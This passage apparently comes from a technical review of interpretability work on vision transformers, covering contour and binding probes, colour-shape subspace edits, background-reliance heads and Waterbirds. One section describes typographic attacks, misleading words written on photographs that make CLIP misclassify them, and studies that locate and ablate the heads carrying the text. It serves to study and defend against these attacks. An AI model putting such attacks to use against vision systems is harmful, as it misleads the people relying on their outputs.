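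The agreement is good evidence that many of the same heads respond to the rotation in drawings and photographs. It doesn't show whether these heads respond to continuity or similarity, because rotating a patch disrupts both in all three kinds of image.

### The binding probe

To find out whether the rest of the network uses these heads, Tartaglini and Lepori needed a later result that continuity should affect. They chose object binding, the grouping of patches that belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, had shown that a small classifier, or probe, can detect this grouping from pairs of patch tokens. In the version that Tartaglini and Lepori used, the estimated probability that tokens $x$ and $y$ belong to the same object is

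$$P(\text{same}) = \sigma(xWy^\top + b)$$

where $W$ is a learned symmetric matrix, $b$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ converts the score into a probability.

Multiplying the tokens lets the probe check whether they match. Suppose all tokens of one blob have the value +1 along some direction, and all tokens of another have −1. The product is +1 for two patches of the same blob and −1 for patches of different blobs. No weighted sum of the two values can separate these cases.

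The training images contained two identical blobs, 5 to 12 pixels apart, so the probe could not distinguish them by colour or shape. Tartaglini and Lepori tested it on new images of intact blobs and on two kinds of scrambled image. For one kind, they rotated each of the blobs' patches in place, and for the other, they shuffled the patches among the positions a blob occupied. The table gives the probe's accuracy at each model's best layer, using the better of the two results for scrambled images. Always giving the more common answer would score 50.1%.

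| Model | Blobs, intact | Blobs, scrambled | Curves, intact | Curves, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 91.2% | 85.1% | 86.9% | 76.3% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 98.7% | 87.2% | 97.3% | 80.7% |
| MAE ViT-B/16 | 99.0% | 87.3% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 95.5% | 84.7% | 89.4% | 77.7% |
| Supervised ViT-B/32 | 95.5% | 83.6% | 90.9% | 75.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 81.3% | 89.9% | 80.5% |
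| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 90.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 76.0% |

Scrambling lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points for blobs and 9 to 17 for curves, so an intact outline helps. But accuracy on scrambled images stayed far above 50.1%, which means most of the probe's success doesn't depend on the outline. Proximity is one likely reason, since a scrambled blob's patches are still close together.

The drop may also overstate the role of continuity, because the probe was trained on intact images and scrambling produces tokens unlike any in its training data. Training a second probe on scrambled images would show how much information about the objects remains without a continuous outline.

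### Ablating the highest-scoring heads

For each layer that they probed, Tartaglini and Lepori mean-ablated the five highest-scoring heads up to that point and tested the probe again. A drop in accuracy on intact blobs alone would be hard to interpret, because removing a head that conveys colour or position could cause one too. Such a head should also matter for scrambled blobs, though. They therefore defined selectivity as the difference between the two drops:

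$$\text{selectivity} = \Delta_{\text{intact}} - \Delta_{\text{scrambled}}$$

If an ablation costs 6 points on intact blobs and 2 on scrambled ones, its selectivity is 4.

This measure is slightly biased towards a positive result, because accuracy starts further above chance on intact blobs. Suppose an ablation removes a tenth of the probe's advantage over chance in DINOv2. Based on the accuracies in the table, this lowers accuracy by 4.9 points on intact blobs and 3.7 on scrambled ones, so selectivity is 1.2 even if contours play no special role. Tartaglini and Lepori addressed this by comparing the results with those for 20 random sets of heads for each layer, matched for the number of heads removed from each earlier layer.

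The contour heads were often more selective than the random sets, but not in every layer. Tartaglini and Lepori conclude that these heads were typically more selective in at least one layer per model. With 12 layers to choose from, this could easily happen by chance. Their graphs compare each result with the middle half of the random sets, and a random set has a 25% chance of landing above that range. With 12 independent layers, it would do so at least once about 97% of the time. The layers aren't independent, so the true figure is lower, but choosing the best layer still favours a positive result. Choosing the layer on one set of images and measuring selectivity on another would be more convincing.

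Other features of the design make a positive result less likely. Many models have more than five heads that could count as contour heads, so some random sets probably include a few of them, and the contour heads left in place may compensate for the five removed. Tartaglini and Lepori call the ablation results positive but "somewhat preliminary". The evidence that some heads are sensitive to the outline is considerably stronger than the evidence that binding depends on those heads in particular.

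### Colour gradients and waves

*AttentionViz* provided early evidence in 2023 for heads that respond to hue, brightness and orientation. The researchers gave a supervised ViT with 32-pixel patches synthetic images of colour and brightness gradients running in many directions. For each head, they plotted the queries and keys of all patches together in two dimensions, so that a query and key close together usually indicate strong attention between their patches.

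The plot for one of the two heads mentioned earlier arranged grey patches by brightness, and the plot for the other arranged coloured patches by hue. Similar patches lay close together wherever they had been in the image, which is evidence against the heads grouping them by position. For images of regular waves, one head's plot arranged patches by wave spacing along one axis and by wave angle along the other. In images of concentric circles, patches attended to other patches with similar curvature.

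These heads may still have a more general role. If hue is the only thing that varies in an image, any head that attends to similar patches will sort them by hue. To show that a head specialises in hue, one would have to vary hue and brightness independently and measure the head's response to each.

The study also had no untrained network for comparison, no matched control images and no numerical score for a head's preference. The researchers picked the heads by looking through 144 plots, each based on only ten images. They left value vectors and causal tests to future work, so the plots show what these heads attend to but not what they pass on.

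*Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases* (Bahador, 2025) relies on attention maps in a similar way. Bahador fine-tunes a ViT on images of a single line and describes three heads as edge detectors. But the line is the only object in these images, so a head that attends to anything different from the background could produce the same maps.

Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, added several of the missing controls for orientation. They used striped patterns at 36 angles, with five stripe widths and four positions of the stripes, 720 images in all. If a unit's response at angle $\theta_k$ is $r_k$, shifted so that the lowest response is zero, its selectivity is

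$$\mathrm{OSI} = \frac{\left|\sum_k r_k\,e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k r_k}$$

The score is 0 if the unit responds equally to all angles and 1 if it responds to only one. The formula doubles the angle because stripes look the same after a half turn.

Mohan and colleagues then shuffled the angle labels many times to see how high a score could be by chance. They had scored each unit at the best of five stripe widths, which can raise the score by chance, so they also took the best of the five widths in every shuffle.

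Shuffling shows that a unit's response depends on the angle, but this dependence may not come from training. Stripes at different angles contain different pixels, so even a unit with random weights can respond to them differently. Mohan and colleagues therefore tested an untrained version of a large CLIP-style model. Training increased the number of orientation-selective units in the early and middle layers and reduced it in the deep ones. The units were MLP neurons, so these results don't identify any attention heads, but the same images and checks would work on a head's output.

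### Swapping colour and shape inside a layer

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) edited the network's internal representations of colour and shape. They fine-tuned several ViTs to judge whether two drawn objects matched in both colour and shape. The objects came in 16 colours and 16 shapes, and each filled 2×2 patches. Their main model, CLIP ViT-B/16, judged 99.3% of new images correctly.

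They then looked for a subspace, a set of directions in the residual stream, that held only colour, and another that held only shape. The method, distributed alignment search, comes from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It learns a rotation $R$ of the token vectors and a mask $m$ of zeros and ones that selects some of the rotated coordinates. The edit replaces those coordinates of a token $z$ with the ones from a token $z_s$ in another image:

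$$z' = \big[(1-m)\odot zR + m\odot z_sR\big]R^\top$$

Suppose an image shows a red cross and a blue cross, so the correct answer is "different". Replacing the blue cross's colour coordinates with those of a red object from another image should change the answer to "same". In these cases the correct answer for the other image was also "different", so the edit couldn't succeed by copying that answer.

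The swaps worked well in CLIP's early layers, where changing colour left shape intact and vice versa. From layer 5 onwards they did no better than chance. DINOv2 gave similar results, but colour and shape were less clearly separated in DINO, MAE and the supervised ViT. As a control, Lepori and colleagues copied the coordinates from the wrong object in the other image. This did no better than chance, so the successful swaps required information from the correct object.

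A learned subspace can still be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an "interpretability illusion", in which an edit changes the output through a route the network doesn't normally use. Suppose a token's first coordinate encodes colour but no later layer uses it, and its second coordinate is always zero but would change the answer if it weren't. Blue is (−1, 0) and red is (1, 0). If the search finds the direction (1, 1), replacing blue's component along it with red's gives (0, 1). The edit then changes the answer through the second coordinate, even though that coordinate is zero for both colours. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) lists this illusion among the main criticisms of the method.

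The wrong-object control doesn't rule out this illusion. In the example, copying from another blue object would leave the token at (−1, 0), so the control would fail, as it should, even with the illusion present. Lepori and colleagues applied the method to the residual stream and describe this as best practice for avoiding the problem. One could also check whether the part of the subspace that later layers use varies with colour in the unedited network.

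A genuine colour subspace shows that the residual stream at that layer contains colour information in a form that can affect the answer. It doesn't identify a colour head, because it doesn't show which component put the information there. Colour may not need a head, since the first tokens are a linear function of the pixels and already contain it. Shape more plausibly requires attention, because each object covers four patches.

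To connect a subspace to heads, one could measure how much each earlier head writes into it and then ablate only that part of the head's output. The attention patterns hint at where to start. In the layers where the swaps worked, most of CLIP's heads attended within one object, and from about layer 6 most of them attended elsewhere. Lepori and colleagues leave identifying the heads and MLPs responsible to future work.

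### From drawings to photographs

Lepori and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned models on 1,024 realistic computer-generated scenes of two objects on a table. CLIP was right 93.9% of the time, but DINOv2 scored 48.0% and the other models 50% to 53%, no better than guessing. All the pretrained models had scored at least 95% on the drawings. In DINOv2, attention still moved from within objects to between them, much as it did for drawings. An attention pattern can therefore carry over to realistic images without the ability that seems to depend on it.

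The binding results differ even more. On blobs, MAE had the highest accuracy of the seven models, at 99.0%. On photographs, Li, Salehi and colleagues found that a larger MAE reached only 76.3%, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different" and 90.2% for DINOv2-Large. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) also found that MAE was close to chance on photographs. The model sizes and baselines differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but MAE's success on blobs doesn't carry over to photographs.

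The objects in the blob images are always identical and close together, so class and distance vary little or not at all. Photographs vary more in both, and Singal found that the probe's results on DINOv3 varied with both. The probe's average probability that two patches of one object belonged together fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects if they belonged to the same class.

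Exact control over the image is still useful because it can reveal a response that other cues would hide in a photograph. The correlation with ImageNet scores suggests that the contour heads' response often carries over to photographs, but the ablations covered only blobs and curves. Repeating the ablations with a binding probe trained on photographs, and comparing patch pairs at equal distances, would show whether these heads also contribute to binding when colour, texture and familiar objects are available.

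## Photographs with added text or removed backgrounds

Researchers can edit a photograph by writing a word across it or by covering everything except the main object. They know exactly which pixels changed, which gives them some of the control they would have with a drawn image. They have used these edits to find attention heads that seem to process text or background, and then ablated those heads to test whether they had chosen correctly.

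### Words that override the picture

When the word "Goose" is written on a photograph of a cat, CLIP often classifies the photograph as a goose. Adding misleading text in this way is called a typographic attack. CLIP learned from captioned images, many of which contain writing, so its image encoder gained some ability to read.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads responsible in five CLIP-style models from the OpenCLIP project. They used photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each. This lowered the accuracy of the smallest model, a ViT-B, from 74.4% to 46.9%.

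To find out where the word enters the CLS token, they trained two linear classifiers at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the written word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy for the word was low in the early layers, rose steeply in the second half and exceeded 99% at the end. Both accuracies tended to rise after attention layers and fall after MLPs, so they focused their search on attention heads.

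### Scoring heads by their attention to text

For each head, Hufe and colleagues measured how much of the CLS token's attention to patches goes to patches with text. Averaged over $n$ images, the score is

$$T_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}} A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t\in\text{patches}} A_{h,t}(x)}$$

where $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the weight the CLS token gives to patch $t$. The CLS token's attention to itself doesn't count. If a head puts 0.6 on the CLS token, 0.3 on the text and 0.1 on the rest of the picture, its score is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

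This step used 10,000 photographs with text added at the bottom centre, and every patch in the lowest two rows counted as text. On a 14 by 14 grid, a head with uniform attention would score 2/14, or about 0.14. In the ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network.

Because the text was always in the same place, a head that attends mostly to the bottom of the frame regardless of content would also score highly. Subtracting each head's score on the same photographs without text would correct for this.

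There is better evidence for the highest-scoring head in the ViT-B, head 5 in layer 6. Given one photograph with a word added at a random place and one without, the head's total attention to patches was higher for the first about 89% of the time. The photographs without added words also fell into two groups, and the group with more attention to patches contained watermarks and copyright tags, so the head evidently responds to writing already in the photographs too. When there is no writing, more of its attention stays on the CLS token, which apparently serves as an attention sink.

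### Selecting and ablating the heads

A high score only makes a head a candidate for selection. Hufe and colleagues tested the heads from the highest score down, ablating each one together with those already selected. They selected a head if ablating it improved accuracy on photographs with added words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary photographs had dropped by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. To ablate a head, they set its output to zero at the CLS token and left its output at the patch tokens unchanged.

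The table shows the resulting accuracies. For comparison, it includes a simple defence that finds the text with a text detector and blurs it.

| Model | Heads ablated | Words added, intact model | Words added, heads ablated | Words added, text blurred | Ordinary photos, intact model | Ordinary photos, heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
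| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| ViT-g | 29 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 85.1% | 84.7% |

The largest gain was 22.06 percentage points, in ViT-g. Across the five models, ablation restored between 60% and 73% of the accuracy lost to the added words. Full recovery isn't possible, because the words also cover part of the picture.

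Blurring makes the words illegible but doesn't restore the pixels underneath, so the blurring results give a rough idea of how much was recoverable. Ablation achieved 92% of the gain from blurring in ViT-B but only 67% in ViT-g, so in ViT-g a good deal of information about the word probably reaches the final embedding through other components.

Ablating the heads lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point, but the selection procedure had roughly guaranteed this. Photographs of food and aircraft, which were not used in the selection, provide a more informative test, and accuracy on them fell by at most 1.7 points. When the models had to read words in photographs and choose from a short list, accuracy fell by 12 to 31 points, from 55.5% to 25.0% in ViT-B and from 63.5% to 51.3% in ViT-H. The ablated heads therefore matter much more for reading than for recognising objects, although the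 larger models can still read fairly well without them.

Hufe and colleagues also varied the strength of the intervention. In the selected heads, they set the CLS token's attention to itself to a value $\alpha$ and rescaled its attention to the patches:

$$A'_{\mathrm{CLS}} = \alpha, \qquad A'_t = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A_t}{\sum_s A_s}$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the written word influenced the prediction less and less. This graded response is harder to attribute to general damage than the result of a single ablation, because lowering $\alpha$ below its usual value makes the attack more effective.

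The method also worked on a medical version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, misleading words lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and ablating the heads selected for that model raised it to 81.4%.

### Including the values in the score

A head can attend strongly to a word without passing on anything about it, because its output also depends on the value vectors. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, July 2026) therefore uses a score that combines attention with values.

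Choose a direction $u$ in the head's output space. The head's output at the CLS token along that direction is $F(u) = \sum_k A_k\,(v_k\cdot u)$. The effect of slightly raising the attention score $s_j$ of patch $j$, before the softmax, is

$$\frac{\partial F(u)}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,\big(v_j\cdot u - F(u)\big)$$

Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a patch with text and one without, whose values along $u$ are 3 and 1 respectively. The output is 2, and the derivative for the text patch is 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5. If both values were 2, the derivative would be zero, because moving attention from one patch to the other would not change the output.

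Liu and colleagues kept only positive derivatives and averaged them separately over patches with text ($m_{\text{text}}$) and patches without ($m_{\text{other}}$). The normalised text attribution score is

$$\mathrm{nTAS} = \frac{m_{\text{text}}}{m_{\text{text}} + m_{\text{other}}}$$

A score of 0.5 means that an average text patch contributes as much as an average patch elsewhere. The text appeared at each of the four borders equally often, so that a preference for the bottom of the frame would not raise the score.

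The method used a large number of random directions $u$, with the expectation that some would line up with a text feature. But a head's score is the average over all its directions, and the positive part of the derivative, averaged over random directions, is proportional to $A_j\lVert v_j - o\rVert$, where $o$ is the head's output. The score therefore mostly reflects how much attention the text receives and how far its value vectors are from the head's output. This is an improvement on attention alone, but it doesn't identify any particular text feature.

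The researchers scored heads only in the last 20% of layers and selected those that scored more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. They set $\alpha$ to 1 in the selected heads, so that the CLS token attended only to itself. In a ViT-H/14, this changed 15 heads and raised accuracy on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 typographic attacks, from 53.4% to 76.3%. A stricter threshold of two standard deviations selected only four heads but still gave more than half of the improvement, raising accuracy to 66.5%.

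### Heads that group images by their writing

A second study by the same group, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. It trains a sparse dictionary for each head, which is a large collection of features that together describe the output of the attention layer. Only a few features are active for any one image. Researchers can then look at the images that activate each feature most strongly.

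The top images for an object feature tend to be similar, such as pictures of mallards. The top images for a text feature have little in common except writing, and may include product labels, watermarks and engraved plaques. The clarity score measures how similar a feature's top images are by averaging the cosine similarity between their CLIP embeddings. Heads whose features have low average clarity are candidates for text heads, and finding them doesn't require adding text to any image.

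The choice of embedding matters because CLIP's embeddings reflect the text in an image. If the images used for scoring contain only a few different words, CLIP places images with the same word close together, and a text feature looks like an object feature. Liu and colleagues tested this by writing one of five words on every image. They also measured how much suppressing each head alone improved accuracy under attack. The rank correlation between the clarity ranking and this improvement fell from 0.61 on clean images to 0.17 in a ViT-B/16, and from 0.28 to zero in a ViT-H/14. The correlation did not drop as sharply in either model when they measured the similarity of the same images with DINOv2, which was trained without captions.

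The next table compares the methods on RTA-100 and on ordinary ImageNet photographs, averaged over the same five model sizes:

| Heads selected by | RTA-100 | Ordinary photos |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 55.1% | 81.5% |
| Attention to text (Hufe and colleagues) | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Attribution with random directions (Liu and colleagues, July) | 71.7% | 81.0% |
| Attribution with learned features (Liu and colleagues, November) | 70.8% | 81.1% |
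| Clarity (Liu and colleagues, November) | 69.9% | 80.5% |

The newer methods do somewhat better on attacked images, with a similar loss on ordinary ones. Individual results vary much more. The largest gain in the November study was 46.9 points (95% confidence interval 39.4 to 54.4), for a ViT-H/14 on a set of fewer than 200 photographs of objects with sticky notes. The largest model, ViT-bigG/14, also lost 3.3 points on ordinary photographs with the clarity method.

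Liu and colleagues avoided most of that drop by suppressing a head only on images where its output was unusually long compared with its output on text-free photographs. The drop for ViT-bigG/14 was then 0.4 points, and on average most of the protection against attacks remained. This suggests that many of the selected heads produce longer outputs when text is present, much as the layer 6 head in the ViT-B attends more to patches.

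### Random heads and scrambled letters

A gain in accuracy under attack doesn't by itself show that the right heads were found. Suppressing any late head removes some of what the CLS token learns about the image, and that may include the word. Liu and colleagues therefore drew 20 random sets of heads for each model, equal in size to the clarity selection and from the same layers. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on photographs to which an image generator had added text as neon signs, billboards and the like:

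| Model | Clarity selection | Random sets, average | Random sets, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 |

The selected heads beat all 20 random sets in all five models, though only barely in the largest. If they were no better than random heads, this would happen about one time in 21 for a single model, so the result across all five is strong evidence that they are better. Some random sets still gained more than 16 points, and without this control researchers could easily present such a set as a text-reading circuit.

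The difference between random sets of heads and the clarity selection is clearer on ordinary photographs. Random sets lowered accuracy by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average, depending on the model, while the clarity selection lowered it by at most 3.3 points. The selected heads evidently carry less information about objects than most of their neighbours.

The November study also includes the control that an earlier section suggested, replacing the added words with scrambled letters. The attribution score ranked the heads of the ViT-B/16 almost identically for scrambled letters and real words (a rank correlation of 0.98). In the ViT-H/14 the correlation was 0.79. The score therefore detects heads that respond to the look of writing, whether or not it spells anything. Some of these heads must still convey which word is written, or the attack wouldn't produce that particular wrong answer, but the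 score doesn't distinguish them from heads that only register the presence of letters.

Other fillings for the same border gave different results in the two models. In the ViT-H/14, scores based on a texture, a solid rectangle or a blank border predicted which heads mattered under attack much less well than scores based on letters, with rank correlations of at most 0.18 against 0.35 to 0.39. In the ViT-B/16, scores based on a solid or blank border predicted this about as well as scores based on real words, with correlations of about 0.55 and 0.57. The name "text head" may therefore be too narrow for the smaller model, since the same heads also seem to respond to a plain strip along the image's edge.

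### How deep and how many

All three studies find that the important heads are late in the network and that intervening on a small share of heads weakens the attack substantially. They agree on depth partly because Liu and colleagues intervened only in the last 20% of layers, as they did again in the November study. In a ViT-B/16, these are only the last two layers, which excludes the layer 6 head that scored highest for attention to text.

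The best independent evidence on depth comes from Hufe and colleagues, who found that the word becomes readable from the CLS token only in the second half of the model. In July, Liu and colleagues plotted scores for the whole second half of two models. Text heads were spread fairly evenly there in the ViT-B/16, but the ViT-H/14 had hardly any between layers 22 and 26.

The July method and Hufe and colleagues' search also found similar numbers of heads in the ViT-H/14, 15 and 24 respectively, but the July figure follows almost directly from the threshold. The last 20% of the model's layers contain 96 heads (six layers of 16). If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of these heads, or 15, would score more than one standard deviation above average, whatever the score measures. The stricter threshold is more informative, because it selected four heads where a bell curve would give two.

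*Dyslexify* also gives the wrong total number of heads for its four larger models. Its totals correspond to 12 heads per layer, but these models have 16. With the correct totals, the sets that the paper describes as 4.5% to 10.1% of all heads make up about 3% to 8%.

### Image encoders inside larger models

The results are much weaker for models that answer questions about images. Liu and colleagues applied their method to the image encoders of Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, using multiple-choice questions about photographs with misleading text. Ablating the selected heads in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 raised accuracy by about one point on the easy and medium questions, but ablating a single random set of the same size did equally well. The selected heads gave a better result than the random set only on the hardest questions, where accuracy was 46.9% after ablating the selected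 heads, 46.0% after ablating the random set, and 46.7% with no ablation. In InternVL3.5, ablation changed almost nothing.

A likely reason is that these models pass all the patch tokens to a language model instead of relying on one CLS token. In CLIP, the text can affect the prediction only through the CLS token, and a few heads carry much of it there. When the language model receives the patch tokens, the information can reach it by many other routes. So a head can be essential for transmitting text in one architecture and unimportant in another, even if its attention pattern looks the same.

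### Text detectors without a measurable effect

Bahador's *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images* (2025) makes a similar claim about text on much weaker evidence. The images were spectrograms, which show how a sound's frequencies change over time, with irrelevant axis labels and titles. Bahador describes some early heads as text detectors based on their attention maps. Ablating heads raised the model's error by less than 1%.

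An effect that small neither confirms nor refutes the description. The task didn't require the labels, so a well-trained model should perform almost as well without its text detectors, if it has any. Ablation would be informative here only on a task in which text matters, as in a typographic attack. The obvious test of the attention claim itself is to remove the labels from each spectrogram, or scramble their letters, and measure whether the heads' attention moves.

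### Removing the object or the background

Text heads are relatively easy to study because the experimenter adds the text and knows where it is. For backgrounds, the experimenter first has to decide which part of a photograph is the object. Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *CIGMA*, used the model's predictions to do this. For each correctly classified photograph, they searched for a small, smooth region that preserves the prediction when a flat colour replaces everything else. They treated this region as the foreground and the rest as the background.

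Let $S$ be a mask that is 1 in the foreground and 0 elsewhere, and let $B$ be an image filled with the photograph's average colour. The two edited, or counterfactual, versions of a photograph $I$ are

$$I_{-\mathrm{fg}} = (1-S)\odot I + S\odot B, \qquad I_{-\mathrm{bg}} = S\odot I + (1-S)\odot B$$

The first version lacks the foreground and the second lacks the background. Write $q$ for the model's predicted class probabilities on the original, and $q_{-\mathrm{fg}}$ and $q_{-\mathrm{bg}}$ for those on the edited versions. The foreground and background information gains measure how much the prediction changes:

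$$\mathrm{FIG} = \mathrm{JS}(q, q_{-\mathrm{fg}}), \qquad \mathrm{BIG} = \mathrm{JS}(q, q_{-\mathrm{bg}})$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from earlier, but with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat and the maximum is about 0.69 instead of 1.

To score a head, Maliha and Hougen set it to zero and measured the background gain again. The score is the average fall over $N$ photographs:

$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathrm{BIG}_i - \mathrm{BIG}_i^{(-h)}\right)$$

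Suppose that covering the sea behind a gull changes the prediction by 0.20 nats in the intact model and by 0.12 nats without head $h$. The score for this photograph is 0.08, which suggests that the head helped the sea influence the prediction. If removing the head raises the change from 0.10 to 0.12 nats on a second photograph, the score there is −0.02 and the average over both photographs is 0.03.

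The background influence ratio summarises the balance between the two gains:

$$\mathrm{BIR} = \frac{\mathrm{BIG}}{\mathrm{FIG} + \mathrm{BIG}}$$

A ratio above 0.5 means that removing the background changes the prediction more than removing the foreground does. With gains of 0.30 for the foreground and 0.20 for the background, the ratio is 0.4.

### Removing 16 heads

Maliha and Hougen tested three vision-language models, InternVL2-26B, LLaVA-1.6 and LLaVA-1.5-13B, on three datasets of small photographs. The mask search ran for 250 steps on a 32 by 32 grid, and the 35% of pixels with the highest mask values became the foreground. Maliha and Hougen scored every head on 40% of the correctly classified training images and removed the 16 highest-scoring heads.

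According to *CIGMA*, accuracy rose by 7.6 to 24.8 percentage points over the unmodified models, and reliance on the background fell by 79.5% to 88.1%. After the removal, the average gain was 0.021 nats for the background and 0.285 for the foreground, a ratio of about 0.07. The head rankings were also stable, with correlations above 0.9 across different random subsets of images.

A separate analysis by layer is hard to reconcile with these gains. Four of the 16 heads were in early layers, eight in middle layers and four in late ones. Removing only the early, middle or late heads lowered accuracy by 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 points, yet removing all 16 reportedly raises it by at least 7.6 points. The background ratio shows a similar mismatch. If it fell by 79.5% to 88.1% to reach about 0.07, it started at about 0.34 to 0.58, but the three partial removals lowered it by only 0.015 to 0.035 each.

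Redundancy could explain part of the difference in the ratio. MambaVision's attention blocks, for example, mattered far more together than one at a time. Redundancy is less likely to explain the difference in accuracy, because the effect would have to change direction as well as size. The two analyses may have used different baselines.

### What the background score can miss

The biggest problem is the definition of the foreground. If a model recognises gulls mainly by the sea, the region that best preserves its prediction will include some sea. That sea then counts as foreground, so covering the rest of the picture changes little, and a head that transmits information about the sea gets a low score.

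The mask is chosen to minimise almost the same quantity that the background gain later measures. The main term in the search objective is the divergence between the predictions on the original image and on the foreground alone. This divergence is the background gain before the final step turns the soft mask into a hard one. A low background gain in the intact model is therefore partly a result of the search.

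Maliha and Hougen tried ten mask settings, including different sizes, resolutions and a blurred background instead of a flat one. The final ratio stayed between 0.065 and 0.075, so the result doesn't depend on the exact settings. But all ten masks shared the same principle, so they could all include background in the same way. Outlines drawn by people would be a better check.

The score can also rise because removing a head makes the model less confident. For example, a model might give a gull a 90% probability of being a seabird, and 50% once the background is covered, which is a background gain of 0.10 nats. If removing a head halves all the model's logits, the probability falls to 75% for the original photograph and stays at 50% for the one without the background. The background gain drops to 0.03, so the head scores about 0.07, even though the model relies on the background as much as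 before relative to its other evidence. The foreground gain would usually fall too, so reporting the change in both gains for each head would help expose the problem.

Like most ablation scores, this one measures the change in the model's final prediction, not the change in the head's own output. A head that responds strongly to the background without affecting the prediction would therefore score near zero. One could also measure the change in the head's output, but a picture that is 65% flat colour is unlike most training images, so the risks described earlier apply.

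The scoring also uses only photographs that the model classified correctly. In these, the background usually supports the right answer or doesn't interfere with it. Heads that let a misleading background override the object may matter most in the misclassified photographs, which were left out.

### Waterbirds

Testing a model on images with backgrounds known to mislead avoids several of these difficulties. The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A model that relies on the background tends to mistake a duck in a forest for a land bird. Average accuracy can hide this, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) addresses the same weakness and lists background and gender among the attributes that distort CLIP's predictions for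 under-represented groups.

Gandelsman and colleagues ablated CLIP heads whose text captions described places, and worst-group accuracy rose from 48% to 73%. Lu and colleagues (2026) raised it from 47.0% to 60.1% by removing selected heads. Removing random heads raised it to only 49.9%, so about 10 of the 13.1 points gained depend on which heads were chosen.

Maliha and Hougen report that InternVL2-26B's worst-group accuracy rose from 68.9% to 86.2% and its average accuracy from 87.4% to 91.8%. A rival pruning method reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.1%. That method chose its heads and tokens by a different rule, so it isn't a substitute for a test with 16 random heads. The three studies' gains aren't directly comparable because their starting points differ.

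These results are better evidence of background processing than a low background ratio, because accuracy improves on images where the background is misleading. However, the ablation might instead bias the model toward one answer. If a model does worst on water birds in front of land, any ablation that makes it more inclined to answer "water bird" will raise worst-group accuracy until another group becomes the worst. This bias would reduce accuracy on land birds in front of water, whereas removing background information should improve accuracy on both groups, so the accuracies of all four combinations of bird and background are worth reporting. Average accuracy rose in InternVL2-26B, which makes a mere change of bias less likely in that model.

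Errors on images with unusual backgrounds can have causes other than the background. Agarwal and colleagues point out that many errors on CounterAnimals, a benchmark of animals in common and uncommon settings, come from differences in viewpoint or scale, or from confusing similar species.

Waterbirds was made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, which offers a way around this. Pasting the same bird onto both land and water keeps its species, pose and size fixed, and a second land scene can serve as a control, like the same-class backgrounds described earlier. If a head transmits the type of background, its output should change more between land and water than between the two land scenes, and ablating it should reduce errors specifically on the birds whose classification changes with the background.

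## From a measured shift to a claim about a head's function

Suppose a head shifts much more when photographs lose their colour than it does under a matched control edit, and ablating it makes a classifier confuse lemons with limes. Calling it a "colour head" would suggest that it responds to colour in general, does little else, and is the main place where the network handles colour. Any of these claims can be false even if every measurement is correct.

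### Other explanations for the same result

The table gives invented results for three heads. Each number is the shift that remains after subtracting the shift caused by a control edit, as a share of the distance between unrelated images.

| Edit | Head R | Head S | Head T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert to greyscale | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rotate the hue | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Add a word | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

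An experimenter who tried only greyscale conversion would call all three "colour heads". That name is too broad for head S, which responds to whether a picture has colour but not to which colours it has. Head T has at least two roles. To test whether T's output represents them separately, one can remove only the part along the colour direction and check whether the model can still read the added word.

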